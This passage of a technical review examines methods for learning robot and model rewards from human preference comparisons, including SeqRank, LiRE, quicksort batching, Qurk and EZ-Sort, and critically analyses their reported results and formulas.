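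For separate pairs, $\Delta$ is zero. For the chain, Hwang and colleagues show that it probably grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of segments, because long steady stretches are rare. For the tree, their limit is close to twice the number of segments. In rounds of 100 answers, with 95% confidence, these limits make the square root about 2.7 times as large for the chain as for separate pairs, and about ten times as large for the tree. The tree's extra pairs therefore don't make up for its extra dependence in this part of the bound, though the comparison is incomplete because $C$ also differs between the methods.

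Hwang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they compare how fast the penalty shrinks as the number of rounds, $T$, increases. It shrinks as $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ for both separate pairs and the tree, and more slowly, as $\sqrt{(\ln T)^2/T}$, for the chain. Two penalties can shrink at the same rate even if one is always ten times the other, so equal rates don't mean that learning from the tree is as reliable as learning from the same number of answers about separate pairs.

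The chain's slower rate seems to be a by-product of the proof. If each round has a fixed number of segments, it also has a fixed maximum number of pairs, so no pair can depend on more than that many others. Using this maximum in the bound gives the chain the same rate as the other two methods.

They also argue that SeqRank reduces the training loss faster. In their analysis, the loss falls in proportion to the number of reward model updates, which is the number of pairs divided by the batch size. More pairs per round therefore reduce the loss more per round. But a developer with separate pairs could make as many updates by training on the same data again, at some risk of overfitting.

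The proofs assume that the reward is a linear function of a segment's features and that answers always match the true reward. Under those conditions, the bounds show that the reward model can still learn eventually despite the dependence. They don't show that implied pairs improve the model at any particular budget, and Hwang and colleagues list a tighter bound as future work.

### Tests with error-free answers

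The main experiments used simulated robots, and a script answered every question in place of a person. The script added up the true reward of each segment and chose the segment with the higher total. It made no mistakes and never declared a tie. Because it compared totals, its preferences were always transitive and every implied pair was correct. The tests therefore measure how useful implied pairs are when transitivity holds perfectly.

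Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank on five locomotion tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, and six manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer with a robot arm. They added each SeqRank rule to Meta-Reward-Net, an existing method for learning from comparisons, and compared the results with those from its usual separate pairs. All three versions received the same number of answers and trained ten times on each task. The "True reward" column shows the result for a robot that learned directly from the true reward. Locomotion results are total rewards per episode, and manipulation results are success rates in per cent.

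| Task | Answers | Separate pairs | Chain | Tree | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 400 | 862.5 | 883.7 | 907.5 | 957.3 |
| Cheetah run | 200 | 690.2 | 715.8 | 739.4 | 886.9 |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | 353.5 | 479.5 | 728.8 | 843.3 |
| Humanoid walk | 40,000 | 114.3 | 141.3 | 163.8 | 272.5 |
| Hopper hop | 4,000 | 26.2 | 37.3 | 100.1 | 273.5 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 99.3% |
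| Door open | 10,000 | 77.9% | 77.4% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Drawer open | 20,000 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 68.4% | 55.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Window open | 1,000 | 55.9% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 99.9% |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 31.0% | 30.8% | 48.8% | 91.5% |

The tree did better than separate pairs on all 11 tasks. Its average reward on the locomotion tasks was 29.0% higher, but nearly two-thirds of that gain came from the quadruped task. Without that task, the improvement was 13%. On the manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 65.7% to 82.1%, the 25.0% relative improvement reported in the abstract.

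Results varied widely between training runs. With separate pairs, for example, the standard deviation on door opening was 41 percentage points. Given the reported spreads, the tree's advantage is clear on only two individual tasks, quadruped walk and hopper hop. But the tree was ahead on every task, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and its average advantage on manipulation is also larger than noise would explain.

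The evidence for the chain is much weaker. It improved locomotion by 10.3% on average, which could be due to chance. It improved manipulation by only 1.2%, and did worse than separate pairs on three of the six tasks. Two of those differences were tiny, but on "sweep into", where the arm sweeps an object into a hole, success fell from 68.4% to 55.7%. That drop could also be noise, because the standard deviation for the chain was 48 points.

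Hwang and colleagues suggest that generalisation error may explain the chain's poor manipulation results. But if dependence between pairs were the cause, the tree should have done even worse, since it has more pairs and they overlap more. It seems more likely that the tree's choice of questions helped. The comparisons can't settle this, because the tree differs from separate pairs in both the questions people answer and the implied pairs added. Training a robot on the answers to the tree's questions, without the implied pairs, would separate the two effects.

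On the quadruped task, Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of answers from 100 to 4,000. Both SeqRank rules gave higher and more consistent rewards with more answers. With enough answers, the robot trained using the tree outperformed the one trained on the true reward. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward being dense, meaning it guides the robot at every step.

Most of these budgets would be demanding for a person. At ten seconds per answer, the humanoid task would take 111 hours.

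### A real robot and real people

In the real-robot test, a UR-5 arm that could move in eight directions had to place a block at a target position. It trained for 20,000 steps in a simulator and then for 3,000 steps in the real world, where a new reward model learned from 800 answers. Success rates were 34.4% with separate pairs, 41.0% with the chain and 50.5% with the tree. The reward model's accuracy rose in the same order, from 75.8% to 80.9% to 84.9%. Hwang and colleagues give no error margins for these figures and don't say in the main text whether the answers came from people or from a script.

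Another experiment certainly used human answers. Its 35 participants taught a simulated cheetah to run as fast as possible. Five of them trained it from scratch with 200 answers. The resulting rewards were 38.6% higher with the chain than with separate pairs, and 47.7% higher with the tree. Five people are too few to estimate either gain reliably. The other 30 gave only 20 answers each to adjust models that had already learned from simulated answers. Both SeqRank rules beat separate pairs again, but that earlier training makes it harder to tell how much the human answers contributed.

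Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, with higher scores also meaning less stress. The averages were 2.20 for separate pairs, 3.00 for the chain and 3.93 for the tree, and Hwang and colleagues report all the differences as statistically significant. Participants said it was convenient to compare each new segment with their favourite so far. In the tree, the person usually sees the same favourite many times in a row, so only the other segment is unfamiliar. The chain also introduces one new segment per question, so its lower score suggests that people valued a stable standard of comparison.

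Preferences in this experiment were likely to be transitive. Hwang and colleagues report on their project page that the participants' most important criterion was how far the cheetah had moved. Someone who judges by distance alone can misjudge two similar runs but is unlikely to have preferences that form a cycle. Cycles are more likely when people weigh several qualities, such as the accuracy, tone and length of a chatbot's answers.

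## Placing each new item by binary search: LiRE

In SeqRank, a person answers one question about each new segment, and most of the order stays unknown. In LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation), by Choi and colleagues, the person answers questions about each new segment until its place in a ranked list is known. The same number of answers covers fewer segments but gives the order of every pair in the list.

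Choi and colleagues designed LiRE for offline learning, in which the robot learns only from a fixed set of recordings and never practises. The developer can't show people better behaviour as the robot improves, so it matters more how much the developer learns from each answer about the old recordings.

### How the list grows

LiRE uses binary insertion but lets the person declare a tie. The list therefore consists of groups ordered from worst to best, each holding segments judged equal. The person first compares a new segment with a member of the middle group. If the person declares a tie, the segment joins that group and the search ends. Otherwise the search continues among the better or worse groups, depending on the answer, and a segment that ties with nothing forms its own group.

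The ten segments from the SeqRank example, with rewards 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10, show how many comparisons this takes. Suppose there are no ties, and each step of the search compares the new segment with the one at index ⌊length/2⌋ in the remaining part of the list, counting from zero.

| New segment | List so far, worst to best | Compared with | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
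| 1 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 5, 8 | 5, 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 | 5, 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5, 2, 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8 | 15 |
| 9 | 1 to 8 | 5, 7, 8 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 to 9 | 5, 8, 9 | 21 |

The 21 answers determine the order of all 45 pairs, or 2.1 pairs per answer. SeqRank's tree determined more pairs per answer on this lucky order, with 26 pairs from nine answers, but binary insertion improves more as lists get longer. Choi and colleagues' published pseudocode rounds the midpoint differently and would need 24 answers here, within the worst case of 25.

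Each insertion takes more answers as the list grows, so Choi and colleagues cap the number of answers per list at $Q$, usually 100, and then start a new list. With 500 answers they build five lists, but segments in different lists are not ordered relative to each other. Without ties, five lists would cover at least 130 segments and 1,625 pairs, while a single list would cover at least 89 segments and 3,916 pairs.

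Finally, the system expands each list into all its pairs, including the ties within groups, and trains the reward model on them.

### Where 11.33 pairs per answer come from

Choi and colleagues report that LiRE produced 11.33 pairs per answer in their main robot experiments. Sorting alone can't explain this, because without ties, 100 answers are only guaranteed to be enough to rank 26 segments, which gives about 3.3 pairs per answer. If the segments arrive in random order, 100 answers rank about 28 segments on average, which gives about 3.8 pairs per answer.

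The rest comes from ties. In the experiments, LiRE covered 0.474 segments per answer, or about 47 per list, which form 1,081 pairs. Lists varied in length, and because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, this variation accounts for most of the remaining difference from 1,133.

The lists had only about nine groups on average. A search through nine groups takes at most four answers, however many segments the groups contain, and a tie ends it early. Placing a segment took 2.1 answers on average, consistent with the roughly two comparisons that Choi and colleagues report on their project page. In their theoretical analysis, the number of pairs per answer grows as $M/\log M$ for a list of $M$ segments. But if the number of groups stops growing, the number of answers needed to place a segment also stops growing, and the number of pairs per answer then grows in proportion to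 $M$.

The 11.33 pairs per answer include ties, which are pairs of segments in the same group. Splitting 47 segments into nine groups as evenly as possible produces 100 ties, and a less even split produces more. That leaves at most about ten ordered pairs per answer.

More ties shorten the searches and so yield more pairs per answer, but the person distinguishes fewer segments. When Choi and colleagues widened the range of differences that counted as a tie, LiRE's results got worse. With twice the usual range, LiRE did about as well as separate pairs on a task where a robot arm presses a button from above.

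### Why ties are not transitive

A script gave the answers in most of these experiments. It added up each segment's true reward over 25 steps and declared a tie if the totals differed by less than 12.5. Choi and colleagues say in their appendix that the reward per step ranges from 0 to 10, so totals range from 0 to 250 and the threshold is 5% of that range. They chose this threshold to match the one in an earlier benchmark for a robot of medium ability.

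Ties of this kind are not transitive. For three segments with rewards 0, 10 and 20, the script labels 0 and 10 as tied and 10 and 20 as tied, but ranks 20 above 0. LiRE assumes that ties are transitive, so its list depends on the order in which the segments arrive. If 10 comes first, both other segments join its group, and LiRE records 0 and 20 as equal. If 0 and 20 come first, they form separate groups, and 10 joins the group it is compared with first. LiRE then records either that 20 is better than 10 or that 10 is better than 0, though the script would label both pairs as ties.

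People have similar thresholds. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) developed a theory of preference in which indifference need not be transitive. In *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, Suzuki (2010) retells Luce's best-known example. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is offered 401 cups, which run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. They can't tell any cup from the next, but they prefer the first to the last.

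Luce called preferences with this structure semiorders. For a finite set of items, Suzuki cites a theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes: preferences form a semiorder exactly when some scores $u$ and a fixed threshold $\delta > 0$ reproduce them by the rule

$$x \succ y \iff u(x) > u(y) + \delta$$

Strict preference is still transitive under this rule. If A beats B by more than $\delta$ and B beats C by more than $\delta$, then A beats C by more than $2\delta$. We can therefore safely infer A over C from two clear preferences, but we can't safely infer from two ties that A and C are equal.

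The size of the errors caused by false ties depends on which member of a group the person sees, which Choi and colleagues don't specify. If it is always the group's first member, every other member is within 12.5 of it, so two segments that count as equal can differ by almost 25. Segments in different groups can also end up in the wrong order, but only if the script would have labelled them equal, because the first members of neighbouring groups are at least 12.5 apart. If the system may show any member, a group can spread much further. For example, 10 can join 0, then 20 can join after a comparison with 10, then 30 after a comparison with 20, and so on. Keeping one fixed reference segment per group would prevent this without adding comparisons.

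### What a list shows about strength of preference

Choi and colleagues value ranked lists mainly for what they show about strength of preference. If C ranks above B and B above A, C's lead over A is larger than C's lead over B or B's lead over A. Separate pairs can't show this directly, because each segment usually appears in only one comparison.

The inference is correct but limited, because the list doesn't show which of the two smaller gaps is larger. Without ties, segments with rewards 1, 2 and 3 produce the same list, and therefore the same training pairs, as segments with rewards 1, 2 and 100. Any further information about distance has to come from how many segments lie between two others, which partly depends on what the recordings contain. If most recordings show mediocre attempts, two such attempts can be far apart in the list despite having similar rewards.

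Ties carry information about distance. If neighbouring groups' reference segments are at least 12.5 apart, those of groups five places apart differ by at least 62.5. Luce similarly connects semiorders to utility through the smallest difference a person can notice. However, LiRE's training loss doesn't use this lower bound on distance. A win over the next group has the same label as a win over the bottom group.

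In ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues rank comparisons instead of items, using information about preference strength from outside the preferences, such as response time. Suppose an annotator took 1.2 seconds to prefer A to B and 2.3 seconds to prefer C to D. The reward model learns to score A and B further apart than C and D, even though nobody compared A or B with C or D. A ranked list of items can't provide this information about items it doesn't contain, or show which of two separate gaps within it is larger.

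The method depends on a good signal of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues tested several on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. When they used agreement between annotators as the signal, the model's accuracy on a separate benchmark was 3.0 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It also matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, so this signal saves annotations only for a developer who would have collected all four anyway.

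Response times didn't help on the same data, possibly because annotators also had to rate other qualities and justify their choices, which made the times harder to interpret. Asking people whether each preference was slight or clear improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe other ways to ask about preference strength, such as using a slider or asking which of two comparisons is easier. All of these require more work from the annotator, which LiRE avoids.

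### Results with scripted answers

In a popular benchmark for offline learning, robots can succeed even when trained on the wrong rewards, which makes it a poor test of a reward model. Choi and colleagues therefore recorded their own data from simulated robot arms partway through learning a task. Training on this data with a constant reward of zero led to success rates between 0.2% and 26%, far below those for the true reward.

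The table gives average success rates in per cent over six training runs. "True" is a robot trained on the true reward, and "Pairs" is one trained with an ordinary reward model that learned from separate pairs.

| Task | True | Pairs, 500 answers | SeqRank, 500 | LiRE, 500 | Pairs, 1,000 | SeqRank, 1,000 | LiRE, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press from above | 88.3 | 9.6 | 17.6 | 67.2 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 83.1 |
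| Box close | 93.4 | 10.3 | 13.2 | 51.5 | 17.1 | 46.6 | 89.1 |
| Dial turn | 75.4 | 50.2 | 65.6 | 79.1 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.9 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 90.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| Button press behind wall | 56.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 79.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 81.5 |
| Sweep into | 78.8 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 49.1 | 26.1 | 29.3 | 57.7 |
| Drawer open | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Lever pull | 98.5 | 50.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 50.9 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
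| Average | 86.1 | 40.4 | 50.3 | 74.8 | 43.8 | 54.0 | 82.9 |

LiRE had by far the highest average at both budgets. With 1,000 answers, its average was close to that of the true reward, and it did better than the true reward on the task with the button behind a wall.

The exception was the sweep task, where LiRE did worse than separate pairs, by 15 points with 1,000 answers. Choi and colleagues note that the best robot at any point in training was competitive, whereas the table averages the last five. The lists themselves don't seem to be the problem, because success rose to 99.5% with 500 answers when the team trained the reward model on the same kind of lists with a loss for whole rankings. On most other tasks, that loss did worse than the pairwise one.

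On three simulated walking and hopping tasks with 500 answers, LiRE also earned higher rewards than SeqRank and separate pairs. On recordings that mixed expert and random behaviour, a robot trained with LiRE succeeded at hammering 50% of the time, compared with 6% for separate pairs. But at closing a box, a method that trains the robot directly on preferences, without a reward model, succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 25% for LiRE.

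### Separating the list from the score function

The large table compares two changes at once, because LiRE also uses a different formula to turn scores into preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model the chance that a segment wins is proportional to the exponential of its score. LiRE makes it proportional to the score itself:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{r_i}{r_i + r_j}, \qquad r_i > 0$$

Setting $r_i = e^{u_i}$ gives the Bradley–Terry formula again, so for any fixed set of segments the two formulas can express the same preferences. What changes is the reward that the robot receives. Suppose A is twice as likely to win as to lose against B, and B is twice as likely to win as to lose against C. The exponential formula puts the three scores at equal distances, 0.69 apart, whereas the linear one gives A, B and C scores in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The linear formula therefore rewards the robot more for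 going from good to very good than from poor to mediocre. (The equivalence doesn't carry over exactly to single steps, because a segment's score is the sum over its 25 steps.)

Choi and colleagues tested the formulas separately. With 500 answers, the average success rates over the eight tasks were as follows.

| Score formula | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 40.4% | 50.3% | 45.9% |
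| Linear | 53.7% | 61.8% | 74.8% |

Compared with the results for separate pairs, the linear formula alone added 13 points, the list alone added 5, and the two together added 34. With the exponential formula, SeqRank did better than LiRE, even though it had far fewer pairs per answer. So LiRE's advantage over SeqRank in this experiment depended on the linear formula.

The list also helped much more on some tasks than on others. With the linear formula, it raised success from 8% to 79% on the task with the button behind a wall, which accounts for about 40% of its average gain. It made almost no difference on the two sweeping tasks.

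The amount of training also complicates the comparison. All the reward models trained for 300 passes through their data, in batches of 512 pairs. Five hundred separate pairs fit into one batch, so 300 passes give 300 updates. LiRE had about 5,700 pairs from the same number of answers. If a pass covers every pair, as is usual, LiRE's reward model made about 3,300 updates, 11 times as many.

Choi and colleagues also report results for 5,000 passes, after which separate pairs with the exponential formula averaged 56.7%, compared with 45.9% for LiRE after 300 passes. So a developer using the Bradley–Terry model with only separate pairs could have gained more by training for longer than by switching to LiRE for 300 passes. After 5,000 passes, LiRE reached 74.6% with the exponential formula and 81.0% with the linear one, but it again had about 11 times as many updates as separate pairs. The experiments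 don't include separate pairs trained with the linear formula and as many updates as LiRE, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the ranked list.

The same problem affects one of LiRE's most striking results. With 200 answers, LiRE beat separate pairs with 1,000 answers on seven of the eight tasks, averaging 66% against 44%. But the runs with separate pairs used the exponential formula and probably fewer updates.

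### Longer lists and wrong answers

Choi and colleagues varied the cap $Q$ on two tasks, with 500 answers in total and the linear formula throughout. A cap of 1 is the same as collecting separate pairs, and a cap of 500 gives a single list.

| Answers per list | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press from above | 36.9% | 59.5% | 53.6% | 65.1% | 71.3% | 67.2% | 77.7% |
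| Lever pull | 70.2% | 69.8% | 70.5% | 92.7% | 93.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

Success generally rose with list length, even though longer lists usually cover fewer segments. A single list worked best on both tasks, but the rise wasn't steady on the button task, where results varied widely between runs. Longer lists also produce more training pairs, so the number of updates may again explain part of the improvement.

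The script never made a mistake in these runs. That favours long lists, because a wrong answer can misplace a segment relative to everything else in its list. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by reversing each preference with a fixed probability of up to 30% and turning ties into preferences at the same rate. If placing a segment takes two answers and each is wrong 30% of the time, both are right only 49% of the time. Yet as errors increased, LiRE's success fell less than that of separate pairs. On the lever task, LiRE did better with 30% errors than separate pairs did with none.

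One possible reason is that the reward model fits a single function to all the segments rather than storing a position for each, so correctly placed segments can outweigh a similar one in the wrong place. The five lists also limit the damage, because an error in one doesn't affect the others.

These errors were random and did not tend to form a particular cycle. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can violate transitivity even without errors, and that this is a problem for any reward model with a single score. They suggest building a separate list for each quality that people care about. This could help if someone's preferences are consistent for each quality but conflict when combined, though each extra list would need its own answers.

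### A test with one person

One of the authors gave 200 answers for each method on a new set of recordings of the button task. LiRE split its 200 answers evenly between two lists.

| Score formula | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38.0% | 40.9% | 78.3% |
| Linear | 43.3% | 74.1% | 90.7% |

LiRE did best with both formulas. With the exponential formula, it scored 40 points higher than separate pairs, but only 3 points higher with scripted answers on the earlier recordings of this task. The recordings also differ, so it isn't clear whether the human answers caused the larger gain.

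The test had only one participant, so it can't show how the methods compare for people in general. The participant was also an author and presumably knew which method each question belonged to. In addition, it is easy to judge consistently whether a robot arm has come close to pressing a button. The result shows that LiRE can work with real answers on a simple task, but it is weak evidence about tasks where people disagree or have to weigh several qualities.

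### Waiting for the answers

LiRE has to ask the questions for a list one after another, which Choi and colleagues name as a practical drawback. Each answer decides the next question, and the developer has to place one segment before inserting the next. Twenty annotators can judge twenty separate pairs at the same time, but only one of them can work on a single LiRE list at a time.

Merge sort and quicksort allow more questions at once, quicksort more so than merge sort. Each merge in merge sort is still sequential, because the next question depends on which item won the last comparison, and the final merge involves the whole collection. Quicksort needs only one round, a set of questions that people can answer at the same time, to split a group in two, and it can then split both new groups in the same round. The table compares the methods for 100 items without ties.

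| Method | Answers | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary insertion | at most 573 | at most 573 |
| Merge sort | at most 573 | at most 194 |
| Quicksort | 648 on average | about 13 on average |
| Every pair | 4,950 | 1 |

If a labelling company takes an hour to return each round, binary insertion could take 24 days, while quicksort would usually finish within a day. Quicksort needs about 22% more answers on average (648 compared with 531). At the 10 to 70 cents per pair that the Skywork project paid, the extra answers would cost $12 to $82.

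LiRE's cap on list length reduces the waiting time, because different people can build the five lists at once. Collecting 500 answers then takes at most 100 rounds. A developer could also search for the places of several new segments in the same list at once, then compare with each other only the segments that land in the same gap. Choi and colleagues didn't try this, but it would keep most of binary insertion's reduction in comparisons.

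*Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) measured how much batching comparisons helps when a language model does the judging. The models compared search results two at a time to find the best ten out of 100. The study counted calls to the model instead of comparisons, since one call can process several comparisons. Heapsort, a common choice for this task, needed the fewest calls when each call handled one comparison. But its comparisons depend on one another, so it can't use batches. With just two comparisons per call, quicksort needed about 45% fewer calls than heapsort.

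On one collection of documents, for example, heapsort made 225 comparisons in 225 calls. Quicksort made 245 comparisons but needed only 127 calls in batches of two, and 13 in batches of up to 128. With the large batches, it ran 5.5 times as fast as heapsort on average across six collections.

Fewer calls didn't always save time, though. With batches of two, quicksort made fewer calls than heapsort but took about 10% longer in total across the six collections. A call with two comparisons takes longer than a call with one, so Wisznia and colleagues overstate the saving when they count all calls equally. Quicksort's results were also slightly worse on some collections. Batching doesn't change which comparisons the model makes, but the choice of algorithm does, and language models don't always judge consistently.

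Sending questions to human judges in batches saves waiting time but not labour, because someone still has to answer each question. Binary insertion therefore suits a single annotator, or a project that pays per answer and can wait. Quicksort makes more sense for a large team with a deadline.

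## Experts sorting images, with a model answering the easy pairs: from brain scans to EZ-Sort

Quicksort lets a large team answer many questions at once, but it assumes that its members would give the same answers. Marcus, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Human-powered Sorts and Joins*, tried sorting with crowd workers and found that algorithms like quicksort gave unpredictable results when the question was ambiguous. Combining answers from workers who disagree can create a cycle, and quicksort's ranking then depends on which of the cycle's pairs the workers compared.

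Marcus and colleagues therefore had workers judge every pair. Their database system, Qurk, sent tasks to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for one cent each. In each task, a worker put a group of items in order, so a group of five gave judgments on ten pairs. At least five workers judged each pair. Qurk then ranked the items by how many comparisons they had won.

For 40 squares of known size, this took 78 tasks and gave exactly the right order, a Kendall's tau of 1. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. Having workers rate each square's size from 1 to 7 took only 8 tasks but gave a tau of 0.78, so about one pair in nine was in the wrong order. A combined method started from the ratings and had workers reorder five neighbouring squares at a time, which raised tau above 0.95 with fewer than 30 extra tasks.

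Ratings also produced orders reasonably close to those from comparisons when workers ranked animals by size or by how dangerous they were, but the orders were much less close when workers ranked animals by how much they belonged on Saturn. Marcus and colleagues suggest trying both methods on about ten items and using ratings for the rest if the two orders agree. For larger collections, they suggest training classifiers to do the easier work and leaving the difficult tasks to people.

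### A sorting program that waits for an expert

Judging medical scans takes training, unlike comparing two squares, so each answer costs more. Jang and colleagues therefore used a sorting algorithm in their brain-scan study. Each rater separately sorted the scans by how badly the patient's movement had degraded them.

A standard sorting function needs an immediate answer each time it compares two items, but a rater may close the program and come back the next day. Jang and colleagues solved this without changing the sorting algorithm. Their program stores every answer in a database and runs the sort from the beginning, looking up each comparison as the sort needs it. If an answer is missing, the program stops the sort, shows the rater the pair, stores the answer and starts again. With the stored answers, the sort repeats the same comparisons until it reaches the next missing answer. Ranking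 50 scans this way takes about 200 restarts and some 22,000 lookups, which is very little work for a computer.

Two technicians, one with 8 years of neuroimaging experience and one with 18 months, ranked the same 50 scans. One of them also sorted sets of 30 and 70 scans.

| Scans | All pairs | Answers when sorting | Lower bound without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 105 | 108 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 206 and 211 | 215 |
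| 70 | 2,415 | 310 | 333 |

All four counts are below the lower bound for ranking items without ties. The raters could answer "no difference", but this third answer adds no information in TimSort, the algorithm they used. TimSort only checks whether one item belongs strictly before another, so a tie has the same effect as an answer that confirms the existing order.

The more likely explanation is that TimSort needs fewer answers when the list is already partly in order. If 50 scans start in the right order, it needs only 49. It also needs only 49 if the rater says "no difference" every time, and it then returns the scans in their starting order. The Python version that Jang and colleagues cite sorts fewer than 64 items by binary insertion, after checking for an ordered stretch at the start. With 50 items in random order and no ties, binary insertion takes about 217 answers on average and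 usually stays within a few of that. The raters' lower counts therefore suggest that ties, or some order in the starting list, shortened the sort.

### Fewer answers, but slower ones

Sorting cut the number of comparisons by 83% but the expert's total time by only 58%, from 25.1 minutes to 10.6. The expert took 3.17 seconds per pair when sorting and 1.23 seconds when judging every pair. At the faster pace, the sort would have taken a little over four minutes.

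Jang and colleagues suggest that the expert hurried through the full set because it had 1,225 comparisons, and that the slower answers may have been more careful. The choice of pairs probably also contributed. A sort skips many comparisons between very good and very bad scans, which take only a glance, and keeps the ones between similar scans. Cost estimates that assume every pair costs the same, like those based on the Skywork project's figures, therefore overstate what sorting saves.

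To measure how well the two raters agreed, Jang and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in a set of ratings comes from differences between the items, as opposed to disagreement between the raters, and it equals 1 when the raters agree completely. Their version describes the reliability of the average of $k$ raters. For complete rankings without ties, it is approximately

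$$\text{ICC} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, the correlation between the positions that two raters give the same items. The ICC was 0.77 for sorting and 0.71 for judging every pair. With two raters, these values correspond to rank correlations of about 0.63 and 0.55.

This comparison favours sorting because of how the analysis treated ties. Both raters saw the images in the same starting order, which could inflate their agreement. To prevent this when ranking images by their scores from the full set of comparisons, Jang and colleagues first shuffled the images 100 times, so images with equal scores landed in random order. They didn't do this for sorting, where tied images tend to keep their starting order. Two raters who answered "no difference" to every pair would have an ICC of 1 after sorting and close to 0 after the shuffled analysis. Sorting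 may be as reliable as judging every pair, but this result doesn't show that it is more reliable.

### EZ-Sort: a model answers some of the questions

Ikbeom Jang, the study's first author, later worked with Yujin Park and Haejun Chung to further reduce the number of human answers needed. *EZ-Sort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2025) uses an image-text model to put the images in a rough order, then automatically answers the comparisons that this order seems to settle.

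The rough order comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. For faces sorted by age, the language model GPT-4 writes pairs of contrasting descriptions, such as "rounded cheeks, large forehead" for infants and "defined cheekbones, mature jawline" for adults. CLIP assigns each face to the description that fits it better, then splits each group again using further pairs, for three to five levels. EZ-Sort then merges the resulting groups into three or five broad ones.

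Next, each image receives a provisional score on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players. This score is the base score of the image's group plus a small random amount. The base scores are spread evenly from 1200 to 1800. The difference between two images' scores gives the chance $p$ that one beats the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

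Finally, EZ-Sort runs merge sort. For each comparison, it calculates how uncertain the outcome is. If the uncertainty reaches a threshold, a person answers. Otherwise, the image with the higher score wins automatically.

An automatic answer, unlike an implied pair, can be wrong even if the person is perfectly consistent, because it relies on scores that began as CLIP estimates. Merge sort infers the order of other pairs from both automatic and human answers, so one wrong automatic answer can put many other pairs in the wrong order.

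It therefore matters how EZ-Sort decides which comparisons are safe to automate. The published formula simplifies to

$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - \big(1 - H(p)\big)\,\gamma\,(2 - c)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted outcome in bits, which is 1 for an even chance and close to 0 for a near-certain result. The factor $\gamma$ is 1.2 for images from different groups and 1 for images from the same group, and $c$ is CLIP's average confidence in its placement of the two images. With the published settings, the threshold stays between 0.135 and 0.195.

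The confidence term works backwards in the printed formula. Unless the code differs, EZ-Sort relies more on CLIP's rough order when CLIP is less sure of it. For example, if two faces have scores 450 points apart, the higher one has a 93% chance of winning. When CLIP is completely confident about both faces, the uncertainty is 0.24 and a person answers. When CLIP's confidence is only 0.5, the uncertainty falls to −0.14 and the computer answers.

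### How many answers EZ-Sort saves

EZ-Sort needed 467 human answers to sort 100 faces. Park and colleagues compare this with 582 for the sorting method from the brain-scan study, a 20% reduction. That baseline is high, since a standard merge sort or binary insertion needs at most 573. The table also gives the average for binary insertion when a person answers every question.

| Images | Binary insertion, average | Sorting baseline | EZ-Sort | Saving against baseline | Saving against binary insertion |
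|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 109 | 126 | 89 | 29% | 19% |
| 50 | 217 | 240 | 142 | 41% | 35% |
| 100 | 531 | 582 | 467 | 20% | 12% |

The 90.5% reduction in EZ-Sort's abstract is relative to asking about all 4,950 pairs. Ordinary sorting achieves most of that reduction without CLIP.

Park and colleagues give the theoretical minimum number of comparisons as $n \ln n$, which is 461 for 100 images. The correct minimum is $\log_2(n!)$, or 525, close to the 520 they also mention. EZ-Sort's 467 human answers can be fewer than this minimum because the minimum also counts the sort's automatic answers.

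The EZ-Sort paper also reports that people answered 23.1%, 18.4% and 31.2% of the comparisons for 30, 50 and 100 images. These percentages are too low. Merge sort needs at most 573 comparisons for 100 images, so the 467 that people answered were at least 82% of the total. The same calculation gives at least 75% for 30 images and 60% for 50.

### Dodgersort

EZ-Sort changes its provisional scores only through Elo updates, so it can't learn what a high-ranked image looks like. *Dodgersort* (Park, Chung and Jang, March 2026) adds a small neural network that learns this from the human answers. The network takes CLIP's representation of each image as input and is retrained after every 50 comparisons.

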